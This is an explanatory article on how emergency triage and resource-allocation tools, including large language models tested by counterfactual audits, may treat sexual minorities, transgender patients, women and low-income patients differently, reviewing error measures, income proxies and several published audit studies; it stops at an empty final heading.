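# Bias in clinical AI triage and resource allocation against sexual minorities and low-income patients

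## How clinical triage and allocation tools work and whom they may disadvantage

Clinical triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments triage patients when they arrive, because there are often more than staff can see at once. Allocation means deciding who receives a limited service, such as a care manager, a scan or hours of help at home. Nurses, doctors and administrators have long done both using judgement and printed rules. Hospitals, insurers and health services now also use software, which either makes the decision or advises the person who does. Because this software depends on records of how people lived and how staff treated them, researchers have tested whether it serves some patients worse than others. The groups they have studied include sexual minorities (people who are lesbian, gay, bisexual or otherwise not heterosexual), gender minorities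 (transgender and non-binary people), women, and people with low incomes.

### The five triage levels

Most US emergency departments triage with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent and 5 the least. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts the share at 94%. A nurse works through four questions in order:

1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now? Someone who has stopped breathing gets level 1.
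2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused, in severe pain or in severe distress? Chest pain that may come from the heart gets level 2.
3. How many kinds of resource will the patient use? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5. Any number of blood tests counts as one resource, a blood test plus a chest X-ray counts as two, and tablets or crutches count as none.
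4. Are the vital signs abnormal? A fast pulse or low blood oxygen is a reason to reconsider and perhaps move the patient up.

Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than the clinical facts warrant, and overtriage means rating them as more urgent. Lower ESI numbers indicate greater urgency, so a patient who is given a higher number has lower priority.

The scale can lead to unequal treatment even when nurses follow it faithfully. Level 2 depends partly on how much pain the nurse believes the patient is in. Levels 3 to 5 depend on a prediction of what staff will do, so if doctors order fewer tests for some kinds of patients, an accurate prediction will give those patients lower priority.

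### From records to action

Allocation tools are used further from the bedside. UC Davis Health assigns care managers to its clinics, and *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes the model the health system built to find patients suited to care management among the 160,000 it serves. Other hospitals score patients at discharge and call those at high risk of readmission within 30 days. Radiology departments use software that flags head scans that probably show a bleed and moves them up the list for a doctor to read.

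The Davis model follows the usual steps. It starts from health records and insurance claims. The designers choose a target, the recorded quantity the model predicts, which here is an unplanned hospital admission or emergency visit in the next 12 months. The model uses each patient's record to estimate that risk as a score. Managers set a threshold, and patients who score above it are offered care management. Bias can enter at any step. People who seldom see a doctor have sparse records. The target may be a poor measure of need. The threshold is a policy choice that usually reflects how many places are available. An action such as a phone call is of little use to a patient without a phone.

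Three kinds of tool produce the score, including points-based scores and trained prediction models. Points-based scores are simple enough to add up by hand. LACE, a readmission score, gives points for length of stay, emergency admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* examined LACE and three other readmission models, and found that hardly anyone had tested them for bias, although hospitals had used them widely for more than a decade. A trained prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model fitted to past patient records to predict one outcome. It can weigh hundreds of variables without anyone deciding in advance how much each should count.

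A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can answer written questions, including clinical questions. Staff can give it a case description and ask for an ESI level, even though it was not trained specifically for triage. Any phrase in the description can change its answer, even if the phrase is irrelevant. *EQUITRIAGE (2026)* compared five LLMs with human ESI ratings. The closest, Gemini-3-Flash, matched the human rating in 44.3% of cases. All five were within one level of the human rating in more than 82% of cases, but they seldom used level 1, the most urgent. Gemini-3-Flash assigned level 1 to 1.6% of cases, compared with 16.8% in the human ratings. An LLM that uses level 1 this rarely rates many of the sickest patients as less urgent than they are, regardless of which group they belong to. Developers can also train an LLM further on past triage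 ratings, which makes it a trained prediction model as well.

### Counting a tool's errors

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 100 need urgent care. A tool flags 170 as urgent, including 80 of the 100 who need it.

| | Needs urgent care | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of patients in need whom the tool fails to flag, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of patients not in need whom it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who do need care, here 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half of the flagged patients do not need care, even though the tool flags only 10% of patients not in need, because those patients outnumber patients in need nine to one.

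Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missing 20 but also add to the 90. Calibration is a property of the scores themselves. If the scores are well calibrated, about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% will go on to have the outcome. If need were rarer in one group, the same two error rates would give that group a lower positive predictive value, which is one reason fairness measures can conflict.

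### Sex, gender, orientation and income

Researchers need to know who belongs to each group before they can compare them. *Sex and gender bias in major trauma care* uses "sex" for biological aspects and "gender" for social ones. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a woman, a man or neither, and sexual orientation concerns whom they are attracted to. Many hospital datasets have a single male-or-female field, so a study with "gender" in its title may have analyzed only that field.

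Medical records rarely contain household income, so researchers use a proxy. In the United States, the most convenient one is insurance type, because Medicaid is the public programme for people with low incomes. But Medicaid rules differ between states, and some people qualify through disability or pregnancy. Many poor people also have no insurance or, past 65, appear in the data under Medicare.

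Another common proxy is the median income of the patient's ZIP code. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) used census medians of $24,086 for one ZIP code in the South Bronx and $158,677 for one on the Upper East Side of Manhattan. The contrast between the areas is real, but the average ZIP code holds about 8,000 people, according to *Does neighbourhood deprivation influence low back pain and arthritis*, and half the households in each have incomes below its median. This proxy would therefore classify a low-paid live-in carer on the Upper East Side as rich.

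Area deprivation indices use more information. The US Area Deprivation Index, as described in *The Effect of Race and Area Deprivation on Symptom Profiles*, combines income, education, employment and housing quality into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for poorer areas. People whose only address is a post office box have no score. *Assessment of the ecological bias of seven aggregate social deprivation indices* compared seven such indices with the individual circumstances of 10,000 people in France and found an "area under the curve" close to 0.7. This means that if one deprived and one non-deprived person are chosen at random, the index places the deprived person in the poorer area about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper calls this quite good, which seems fair for mapping disease but somewhat too favorable for auditing decisions about individuals.

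The HOUSES index describes the patient's own home rather than the neighbourhood. Researchers match addresses in health records to public property data, as *Socioeconomic Inequities in Preemptive Kidney Transplantation and Graft Survival* explains. They standardise and add up four features, which *Rural–urban health disparities for mood disorders and obesity in a midwestern community* lists as bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and estimated building value. A widow on a small pension in a large family house will look well off, and a homeless patient has no home to score. Coverage is also incomplete. *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, a study of dementia prediction, had HOUSES data for only one of its two cohorts.

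Misclassification of this kind usually hides a gap. Imagine a tool that misses 30% of poor patients in need and 20% of the others. If only 60% of the patients whom the proxy labels "poor" are poor, and 20% of those it labels "not poor" are poor too, the measured rates come out at 26% and 22%. A true gap of 10 points has shrunk to 4, and a small study would probably miss it. (This assumes that the proxy's mistakes have nothing to do with the tool's.)

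### Three things that "disadvantage" can mean

Bias sometimes means a different decision for the same case. Researchers test for this with a counterfactual audit, in which they change only the patient's stated sex, income or orientation and check whether the decision changes. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, trained an LLM to copy nurses' ratings at Bordeaux University Hospital and then swapped the sex in 72,444 records. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male to get a less urgent rating, and 2.2 points more likely when they repeated the test on US records. They present this as a clue about recorded decisions, not proof of what nurses do at the bedside, and doubt that so small an average shift matters to any individual patient.

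This kind of test does not require a known right answer, so it cannot show which of two answers was wrong. Audits therefore also need to examine whether a change made the triage level more or less urgent. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) counts shifts in each direction separately. Wong found that three LLMs sent patients described as poorer to the emergency room more often, for symptoms that warranted urgent evaluation in anyone, so in that case the richer patients were at greater risk of harm.

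A tool can also make more errors for one group than for another. If 50 of the 100 urgent patients in the table are poor, and the tool misses 15 of them and 5 of the others, the overall false negative rate is still 20%, but it is 30% for poor patients and 10% for the rest. To measure this difference, researchers must know which patients needed care, which they usually learn from what happened later.

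Triage decisions can differ between two groups without errors being more common in either. Stewart, Lu and colleagues (2026) reported an example in *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments*, which followed 64,404 patients in Western Australia. Among men and women matched on age and other illnesses, 2.1% of men and 0.9% of women got the most urgent rating. Men were also at higher risk. In the whole cohort, 9.2% of men and 4.4% of women had a heart attack or unstable angina, or died, within 30 days. Among matched patients who had such an outcome, ratings did not differ statistically significantly between men and women. That comparison had only 1,213 patients of each sex, and staff had put 44 of the women and 28 of the men in the third or fourth of the five urgency categories, so it does not rule out a modest gap.

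Finally, a tool may be consistent and predict its target accurately, yet still direct less care to some patients than to others with equal need. For example, two people may have equally severe diabetes, but one goes to the emergency department when the condition worsens and the other stays home for fear of the bill. A model that predicts emergency visits perfectly will rank the first above the second. A confusion table based on visits will show no errors, so detecting the problem requires a measure of illness that does not depend on using care.

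### How staff decide without the tool

Whether a tool makes matters worse depends on what it replaces. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared nurses' ratings with what later happened in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian hospitals. Nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. They had assigned level 1 or 2 to 66% of the patients who turned out to need critical treatment, a false negative rate of 34%. A hypothetical tool with a rate of 20% would improve on that. However, the study inferred need from the care given, so it would not count a seriously ill patient as undertriaged if staff wrongly sent them home without tests or treatment.

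Evidence on sex differences in triage by humans is mixed. After adjustment, Sax and colleagues found women 19% less likely than men to be undertriaged, although the ratings in Bordeaux and Western Australia might suggest the opposite. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department*, a study of more than 30,000 visits to a Jerusalem hospital, found no difference in waiting time for triage large enough to affect care.

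The evidence on income and insurance is more consistent, and much of it concerns what happens after the triage rating. *Sociodemographic Disparities in Queue Jumping for Emergency Department Care* (Sangal, Su and colleagues, 2023) examined 314,763 visits to two emergency departments of one US medical centre. After adjustment for ESI level and crowding, Medicaid patients were overtaken 11% more often than privately insured patients by people who were less urgent, or who were equally urgent but had arrived later. The study found no such association among the 3.4% of visits with the highest acuity. Software that corrected only the ESI level would not prevent this queue-jumping.

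Admission decisions also vary with insurance. *Association Between Insurance Status and Access to Hospital Care (2019)* examined 215,028 visits for pneumonia, asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease at hospitals with intensive care. Compared with privately insured patients, uninsured patients had 1.66 times the odds of being sent home instead of admitted and 2.41 times the odds of being transferred elsewhere. Medicaid patients had the same odds as privately insured patients of being sent home and 1.19 times the odds of being transferred, so a study that groups Medicaid and uninsured patients together as "poor" will hide a large difference. *To Admit or Not to Admit to the Emergency Department* used household income itself and found that middle-income patients at a single teaching hospital had five times the odds of admission of low-income patients, but the confidence interval ran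 from 1.9 to 14.9, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Dutch ambulance records show that whether triage appears to disadvantage poor patients can depend on adjusting for distance to hospital and other factors. In *The influence of socioeconomic status on pre-hospital triage in the Netherlands*, Gulickx, Lokerman and colleagues (2025) counted it as undertriage when a crew took a severely injured patient to a lower-level trauma centre. This happened to 14.9% of those injured in poor neighbourhoods and 25.9% of those injured elsewhere. But poor neighbourhoods were much closer to the top centres, at a median of 7.5 km against 20.3 km. With distance, injuries and other factors held equal, the odds of undertriage were 30% higher in poor neighbourhoods (confidence interval 3% to 63%). Crews may therefore have been more willing to take a comparable patient from a richer neighbourhood to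 a top centre, even though severely injured people from poor neighbourhoods reached one more often overall.

Neither Sax and colleagues nor Sangal and colleagues report results by sexual orientation, so their studies provide no baseline for sexual minorities. Hospital records often don't include patients' sexual orientation.

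## Testing a model by changing only who the patient is

In a counterfactual audit, the researcher writes the patient's sexual orientation or income into the case, so hospitals don't need to have recorded either. The added phrase, such as "low-income" or "bisexual", is called the descriptor. Much of the evidence on how LLMs treat sexual minority patients comes from these audits.

### What the audit measures

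Suppose the question is whether a case is urgent, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. The version without a descriptor, otherwise identical word for word, is the control. For each case, the auditor subtracts the control's score from the score of the version with the descriptor, and then averages over all cases:

shift = average of (score with descriptor − score of control)

A shift of 0.02 means two more urgent ratings per 100 cases, after changes in opposite directions cancel out. If describing patients as low-income changes five ratings in 100 from non-urgent to urgent and three from urgent to non-urgent, the shift is 0.02, but the flip rate, the share of cases whose rating changed, is 8%.

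LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt sent twice can produce two different answers. An auditor who reports a flip rate therefore needs to know how often the answer flips when the same control prompt is sent again. If that happens in 6% of cases, the descriptor explains little of an 8% flip rate. Random flips mostly cancel out in the net shift, so it is the safer measure when there are enough cases.

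SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an audit of race that uses the simplest form of this design. The researchers took 120 real emergency visits to a Boston hospital and made several copies of each, adding a racial descriptor to the phrase that gives age and sex, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male". They then gave the copies to twenty teams of LLMs. The teams rated the Black version as more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and showed no difference in the other three, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

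Changing only who the patient is and comparing a tool's accuracy across real groups of patients can give different results. A readmission score with no field for income passes any audit of income, but it may still miss more poor patients in need, because their records contain fewer of the past visits it counts. An LLM that rates "low-income" cases as more urgent fails the audit, but its error rates for real poor and rich patients could be equal if the extra urgency happened to offset undertriage from some other cause. The results can differ because the audit changes only a phrase, while a real patient's poverty also affects their illnesses, their past care and what staff wrote about them. Counterfactual fairness is a formal definition meant to account for these effects.

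### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published the best-known audit of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They used 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic, and presented each in 32 versions. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), nine LLMs produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage priority, diagnostic testing, treatment and mental health assessment.

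UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* (2025) reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation for patients described as LGBTQIA+, unhoused or Black, even when there was no clinical need. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients. Mount Sinai reports the direction of this income effect but not its size.

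The most widely repeated number concerns mental health. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* reports that the models recommended mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review, gives the same ratio but relative to "other groups" instead of clinical need. Becker's version fits better with UCSF's account, in which the differences did not match what doctors would recommend. On either reading, we cannot work out how many patients are affected from the ratio alone. Six times as many assessments would be 30% of cases if 5% needed one, and 90% if 15% did.

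The review describes the pattern as consistent across all nine models, whereas Mount Sinai says that "some" models escalated care and that they changed their decisions "occasionally".

### The smaller experiment of October 2024

Five months before the *Nature Medicine* article, the same team posted a preprint with nearly the same title, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024). It describes a smaller experiment with different cases, so the two papers' numbers are not interchangeable. The LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the preprint's 500 synthetic cases, and two doctors checked 200 of them and revised fewer than 5%. The team ran each case on nine other models, once with each of 23 descriptors and once with none. They asked four questions each time, which produced 432,000 answers.

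The questions were multiple choice. Triage was "urgent" or "non-urgent", and mental health assessment was "indicated" or "not indicated". Testing had four options, from none to advanced imaging, and so did treatment, from outpatient care to intensive care. These are the descriptors that changed the answers significantly when the team pooled all nine models:

| Question | More than control | Less than control |
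|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Black, Native American, unhoused, transgender man, transgender woman | none |
| Testing | high-income | low-income |
| Admission | Arab, Black, Middle Eastern, unhoused, transgender man, transgender woman | middle-income, student |
| Mental health assessment | bisexual, gay or lesbian, unhoused, transgender man, transgender woman | none |

Urgency ratings shifted by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than two extra urgent ratings per 100 cases. Recommendations for mental health assessment shifted by 0.025 to 0.322, so the largest shift was about 32 extra recommendations per 100 cases.

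"Gay or lesbian" and "bisexual" appear only in the last row. The preprint's abstract groups LGBTQIA+ patients together and describes them as more likely to be offered urgent care, invasive procedures and mental health assessment. But in the pooled results, sexual orientation affected only mental health assessment, while the transgender descriptors also raised urgency and admission. Low income lowered testing but did not significantly change urgency. The clearest income effect in a single model was in Qwen-2-72B, where "high-income" raised the testing score by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 3, equivalent to moving 22 in every 100 patients up one step.

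The models differed greatly. Omar and colleagues gave each model a "bias score", the average size of its difference from the control across all descriptors, ignoring direction. Scores ranged from 2.2% for a small Gemma model to 25.0% for Qwen-2-72B on mental health, and from 0.7% to 2.3% on urgency. Because the score ignores direction, random variation can only raise it. An unbiased model that flipped 5% of its answers at random would score about 0.8% on 500 cases. The lowest urgency scores could therefore be pure noise, though noise could not plausibly produce a score of 25%. The team could not measure the noise because they ran each version only once.

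### From a changed answer to "bias"

Anyone who concludes from such a shift that a model is biased, in a sense that should worry a hospital, relies on several premises:

1. The two versions differ only in who the patient is.
2. The descriptor, and not chance, changed the answer.
3. The descriptor has no bearing on the right clinical answer.
4. The model would behave in the same way in real use.
5. The change leaves somebody worse off.

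Critics have something to say about all of them.

**Unnatural descriptors.** A triage nurse seldom notes the sexual orientation of a man who has hurt his back. When a test case includes it, a model may treat the mention as a sign that it matters, since people usually mention things for a reason. The versions of the case then differ both in who the patient is and in whether the writer thought it worth mentioning. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) supports this concern. It added favourable and unfavourable phrases about 32 patient characteristics to emergency cases and found that the additions often shifted the severity rating regardless of their meaning.

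The 2024 preprint contains a hint of the same thing. It lists five example cases in which at least five of the nine models began to recommend a mental health assessment when a descriptor was added. One is a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box. In four of the five cases, "heterosexual" was among the descriptors that triggered the change, so prejudice against gay people cannot be the whole explanation.

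The oddness of the phrase describing the patient probably still accounts for part of the difference. An auditor can control for this by comparing two descriptors instead of comparing one with none. Omar and colleagues report that the models recommended mental health assessments about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for patients described as heterosexual, and also more often than for the control. The gap therefore remains when both patients have a stated orientation.

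**Chance and many comparisons.** With 23 descriptors and four questions, the preprint's pooled analysis involved 92 comparisons. If no descriptor had any effect, about five comparisons would still be significant at the usual level of p < 0.05. The simplest correction, a strict one, divides that level by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0005. The urgency shifts (p = 0.02), the admission shifts (p = 0.043) and the reduced testing for low-income patients (p = 0.013) are all above this threshold. Only the findings on mental health and on testing for high-income patients, both reported as p < 0.001, might be below it. This is a reason to rely more on the *Nature Medicine* study for the low-income result, because its main differences persisted after correction for multiple comparisons, according to the review.

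Later audits use better statistics. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, adjusted their p-values and used mixed-effects models, which account for the same case appearing many times. Tessler, Omar and colleagues, in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, ran every version of 100 cases ten times and reported shifts from a neutral control in percentage points. Repeating each version separates a descriptor's effect from the model's ordinary inconsistency between runs.

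Some descriptors carry clinical information. A doctor may reasonably admit a homeless patient with pneumonia whom she would otherwise send home, because the patient has nowhere warm to recover. That difference would count as a shift in an audit. It is much harder to see why a high income should make a scan more useful.

Two doctors reviewed the preprint's cases in which most models had changed their mental health recommendation, and found no clinical reason for a mental health assessment in any of them. The team also questioned GPT-4o about 40 of its recommendations. In 30, its explanation cited the patient's identity, typically on the grounds that LGBTQIA+ or unhoused people are more vulnerable to mental illness. When challenged, the model withdrew 20 of those 30 recommendations and four of the other ten. Omar and colleagues take the reversals as a sign that bias had influenced the original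 answers. The reversals are weak evidence of this, because LLMs often back down when challenged, and the team did not test whether GPT-4o would have withdrawn sound recommendations just as readily. The explanations are more useful, because they suggest that the model was applying statistics about a group to individual patients, such as someone with a sore back.

**Forced multiple-choice answers** can make a small change look large. Models that are 49% and 51% inclined to answer "indicated" hardly differ, yet they may give opposite answers. Fixed options can also hide a change, such as a move from level 3 to level 2 on the ESI when the model calls both "urgent" in a two-way choice. And no option let the model suggest asking the patient how they were feeling, as a good clinician might.

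However, Bontrup (2026) points out in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* that LLMs word their free-text triage advice so variably that it is hard to evaluate. He tested 16 decision models, which assign a probability to each of a fixed set of triage categories. An audit of such a model could measure how much a descriptor changes the probability, even if the answer stays the same. That seems to be the best way to address the objection, at least for tools that provide probabilities.

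The nine models in the preprint all date from 2024 or earlier and have since been superseded. The same team later tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with 32 patient descriptors and a control. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found no improvement over GPT-4o and somewhat worse results on several measures. GPT-5 is no longer new either, so these results don't show how a hospital's current model behaves, but they are evidence against the assumption that this kind of bias fades as models become more capable. The size of an effect in one model is a poor guide to its size in the next, so a hospital would have to repeat the audit whenever its supplier changed the model.

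The urgency shifts in the preprint favoured the marginalised groups because those patients would be seen sooner. This could harm the people who wait longer behind them, or the patients themselves if a high rating leads to an invasive procedure they do not need. Low-income patients got less testing, which harms them if the tests would have found something. Whether any of these differences, including extra mental health assessments, is harmful depends on what the patient needed, which cannot be determined from invented cases alone.

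### Finding a correct answer

Clinicians can supply the missing answer by writing cases for which they agree on the right level of urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* did this for OpenAI's consumer health tool, which launched in January 2026, using 60 cases, each under 16 conditions. The tool undertriaged 52% of the emergencies. But TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that race, gender and access to care did not usually change its advice. The tool was more likely to suggest less urgent care when a user, or a friend or relative, played down the symptoms. A tool can therefore do well on a counterfactual audit of identity and still give dangerous advice to about half of the people who need an ambulance or an emergency department.

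Researchers who use real cases often treat the nurse's recorded triage level as the right answer. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, which audited LLMs on 205 real emergency cases, warns that those ratings may contain unchecked errors and inconsistencies. If nurses undertriage a group, a model that copies them will look accurate. Even a correct ESI level reflects expected resource use as well as illness. *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults* used ESI levels to test whether an LLM could identify the higher-acuity patient in each of 10,000 pairs. It therefore checked the levels against later events, and found that patients with more urgent ratings were more likely to be admitted and to die within 30 days.

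In a 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas judged models' choices by what happened to the patient instead of by the nurse's rating. *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (UT Southwestern, 2026) and *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describe the method. The researchers took emergency records from Stanford Medicine and from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open-source LLMs which patient should have priority. With neutral clinical information, all three models picked the patient who would deteriorate well above chance. The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's summary and asked again. If the model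 now preferred the other patient, the detail had done harm, because it took priority away from the patient who needed it.

The study included 221,556 comparisons using 18 kinds of patient detail. Labelling the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful shifts in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Both figures are the worst results, and the models varied widely. Changing race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

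That last finding helps with the objection about unnatural descriptors, because it means extra text alone cannot explain the effect of the frequent-visitor label. Any added phrase will flip some answers at random, and because the models started out mostly right, random flips would spoil more answers than they corrected. But the details about race, language and insurance were added in the same way and caused no consistent harm.

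Jarrett and colleagues also compared neutral and stigmatising descriptions of the same kind of patient. The stigmatising version did more harm every time, by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They attribute this to wording, but UT Southwestern's examples also differ in content. "17 visits in the past 12 months" includes the number of visits, which "Established patient with multiple chronic conditions" leaves out. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" describes someone in treatment, and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describes someone who is not, a difference a doctor would want to know about. The gap therefore reflects both tone and information, in unknown proportions. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for an effect of tone. A single stigmatising sentence in the notes changed the decisions of nine LLMs, and repeating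 such language changed them more.

Even with the real outcome, the test can't show whether a detail helps the model predict what happens to real patients. The researchers attached each detail to a patient who they knew would get worse, so any loss of priority counted as a mistake. If real frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill, a model that had learned this would do badly on the test even though the label improved its predictions on average. Checking this would require comparing the model's errors among real frequent visitors with its errors among everyone else, which is the accuracy comparison that a counterfactual audit was meant to avoid.

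The study's only indicator of income was insurance type, which made no consistent difference to who went first. This is compatible with the *Nature Medicine* result, where the reported effect of low income was on tests. It is harder to reconcile with Wong's audit, in which LLMs sent patients described as poorer to the emergency room more often, but the audit used a ZIP code in a message from a patient at home, while this study used insurance type in a hospital record.

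For sexual minorities, the psychiatric result may matter more than any direct effect of orientation. In the 2024 preprint, labeling a patient "bisexual" or "gay or lesbian" did not significantly change urgency but did lead to more mental health assessments. If an assessment leaves a psychiatric entry in the patient's record, a model that uses the record at a later visit might give that patient lower priority. Neither experiment tested this sequence, and one assessment is much weaker information than a history of psychiatric emergencies.

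## Extra mental health referrals for LGBTQIA+ patients

The LLMs in the *Nature Medicine* audit recommended more mental health referrals for gay or transgender patients. This may help those patients, since a mental health referral is sometimes the most useful thing a hospital does for someone. That depends on why the model recommends the referral and on what else happens to the patient.

Appropriate screening means asking everyone, or everyone with a given symptom, the same short set of questions and referring those whose answers suggest a need. An unwarranted referral adds care that nothing in the patient's complaint, history or answers supports. Diagnostic overshadowing is more dangerous because it delays or prevents a proper physical assessment. In the strict sense used in *Although I'm mentally ill*, a study of patients' accounts, it means attributing physical symptoms to a psychiatric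 diagnosis the patient already has. Others use the term more widely. Axis Imaging News' *The Joint Commission Issues Sentinel Event Alert on Diagnostic Overshadowing* reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, counts LGBTQ patients among those affected. In this wider sense, a clinician reads a physical complaint as psychological because of who the patient is, whether or not they have a psychiatric diagnosis.

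The Joint Commission's alert, *Diagnostic overshadowing among groups experiencing health disparities* (2022), opens with a 42-year-old woman with a diagnosis of mental illness who saw a gastroenterologist about nausea and stomach pain. The doctor diagnosed a syndrome in which such pain is attributed to the patient's mental and emotional state, and told her she would have to "learn to live with it". She did so for months and began losing weight. *It's not in my head*, a study of people with mental health and substance use conditions, reports a lack of research on how common such cases are, but cites emergency clinicians who recalled two such patients who died and five who suffered irreversible damage after delayed investigation or treatment.

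Transgender patients describe something similar without any psychiatric diagnosis. *Systemic transphobia and ongoing barriers to healthcare for transgender and nonbinary people* analyzed posts under the hashtag #TransHealthFail, in which patients reported that clinicians had blamed hormones for symptoms that began before the hormones did. People interviewed for *Trans and gender-diverse people’s experiences of primary care in Sweden* said that curious staff sometimes paid too much attention to their being trans. (A hashtag for complaints shows what kinds of thing go wrong, but not how often.)

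Clinicians also make the opposite mistake of disregarding gender identity when it may be relevant. One respondent in *Transgender and Gender Nonconforming in Emergency Departments* had a doctor who could not consider that the patient's "female history and male hormones" might bear on the problem. By contrast, *Gender-affirming care through the lens of abnormal illness behaviour*, an opinion article critical of such care, uses "diagnostic overshadowing" to describe a clinician who focuses on gender identity and misses depression. Telling a model to ignore gender identity would therefore prevent some of these errors and cause others.

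### Stomach complaints, dizziness and appointments

Levartovsky and colleagues tested ten LLMs on 100 invented gastroenterology cases involving clinic patients instead of emergencies. Each case had a control version and 33 versions with different descriptors. The models were asked whether the bowel disease was functional and whether the patient needed further tests, an endoscopy, or a mental health referral. Across 136,000 answers, those about mental health referrals often differed substantially between groups. Compared with the control, the odds of a referral were 1.50 times as high for a Black transgender woman (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.84) and 1.44 times as high for a Black transgender man (1.18 to 1.77).

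An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a referral rate of 5% to about 7%, and a rate of 40% to 50%. Both increases are much smaller than the six- to sevenfold increase in the *Nature Medicine* audit. Other groups had odds ratios similar to that of transgender patients, at 1.49 for low-income patients, 1.48 for unemployed patients and 1.63 for Black unhoused patients, so the models may have been reacting to hardship in general.

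The question about functional disease comes closest to a test for overshadowing. In a functional bowel disorder, the gut works badly without visible damage, and doctors sometimes treat it with psychological therapy. If a model mistook physical disease for a psychological problem, it should answer "functional" more often and recommend fewer endoscopies for LGBTQIA+ patients. Levartovsky and colleagues instead single out the mental health referrals, which looks more like an extra appointment than a missed diagnosis. But they asked each question separately, so no model had to choose between an endoscopy and a psychologist, as a doctor with one short appointment might.

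The dizziness audit by Tessler and colleagues found the reverse. They tested 12 LLMs on 100 emergency cases with 33 descriptors and collected just over two million answers to five questions. Mental health referral again varied most, but it was 12.2 percentage points less likely for Black transgender women (95% confidence interval 10.3 to 14.0) and 7.7 points less likely for homeless patients. Omar and Klang worked on both audits, so differences between research teams do not easily explain the conflicting results.

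The initial referral rate may be part of the explanation. A rate must start at 12% or more to fall by 12 points, and a rate close to zero has almost no room to fall. Anxiety is a common cause of dizziness, so models may have referred many of the control patients, and a descriptor could then have moved the models towards some other explanation. This is a guess, but if it is right, the Black transgender woman with dizziness may be missing a referral she needs. In any case, LLMs do not always refer transgender patients to mental health care more often.

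Tessler and colleagues also found that the differences were largest in ambiguous cases and smaller when the case included clearer diagnostic information. Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, found the same pattern in a different task. They asked seven LLMs to act as schedulers and give one appointment to either a transgender or a cisgender (not transgender) patient. When the prompt included only names, ages and identities, the OpenAI and Google models gave significantly more mental health appointments to the transgender patient, while most models favoured the cisgender patient for gynaecology appointments. When the researchers gave both patients symptoms of equal urgency, these preferences weakened but did not disappear.

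In this experiment, mental health appointments are scarce and the transgender patient gets one first. The models' explanations suggest the same stereotype as in the other audits, treating transgender patients as vulnerable without any clinical evidence. When both patients have asked for help, this stereotype benefits the transgender patient and makes the other wait, but it leads to an unwanted referral if the transgender patient came about something else. In gynaecology, it harms transgender men, who are placed behind women even though they may have the same organs.

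### Over-reliance on one detail

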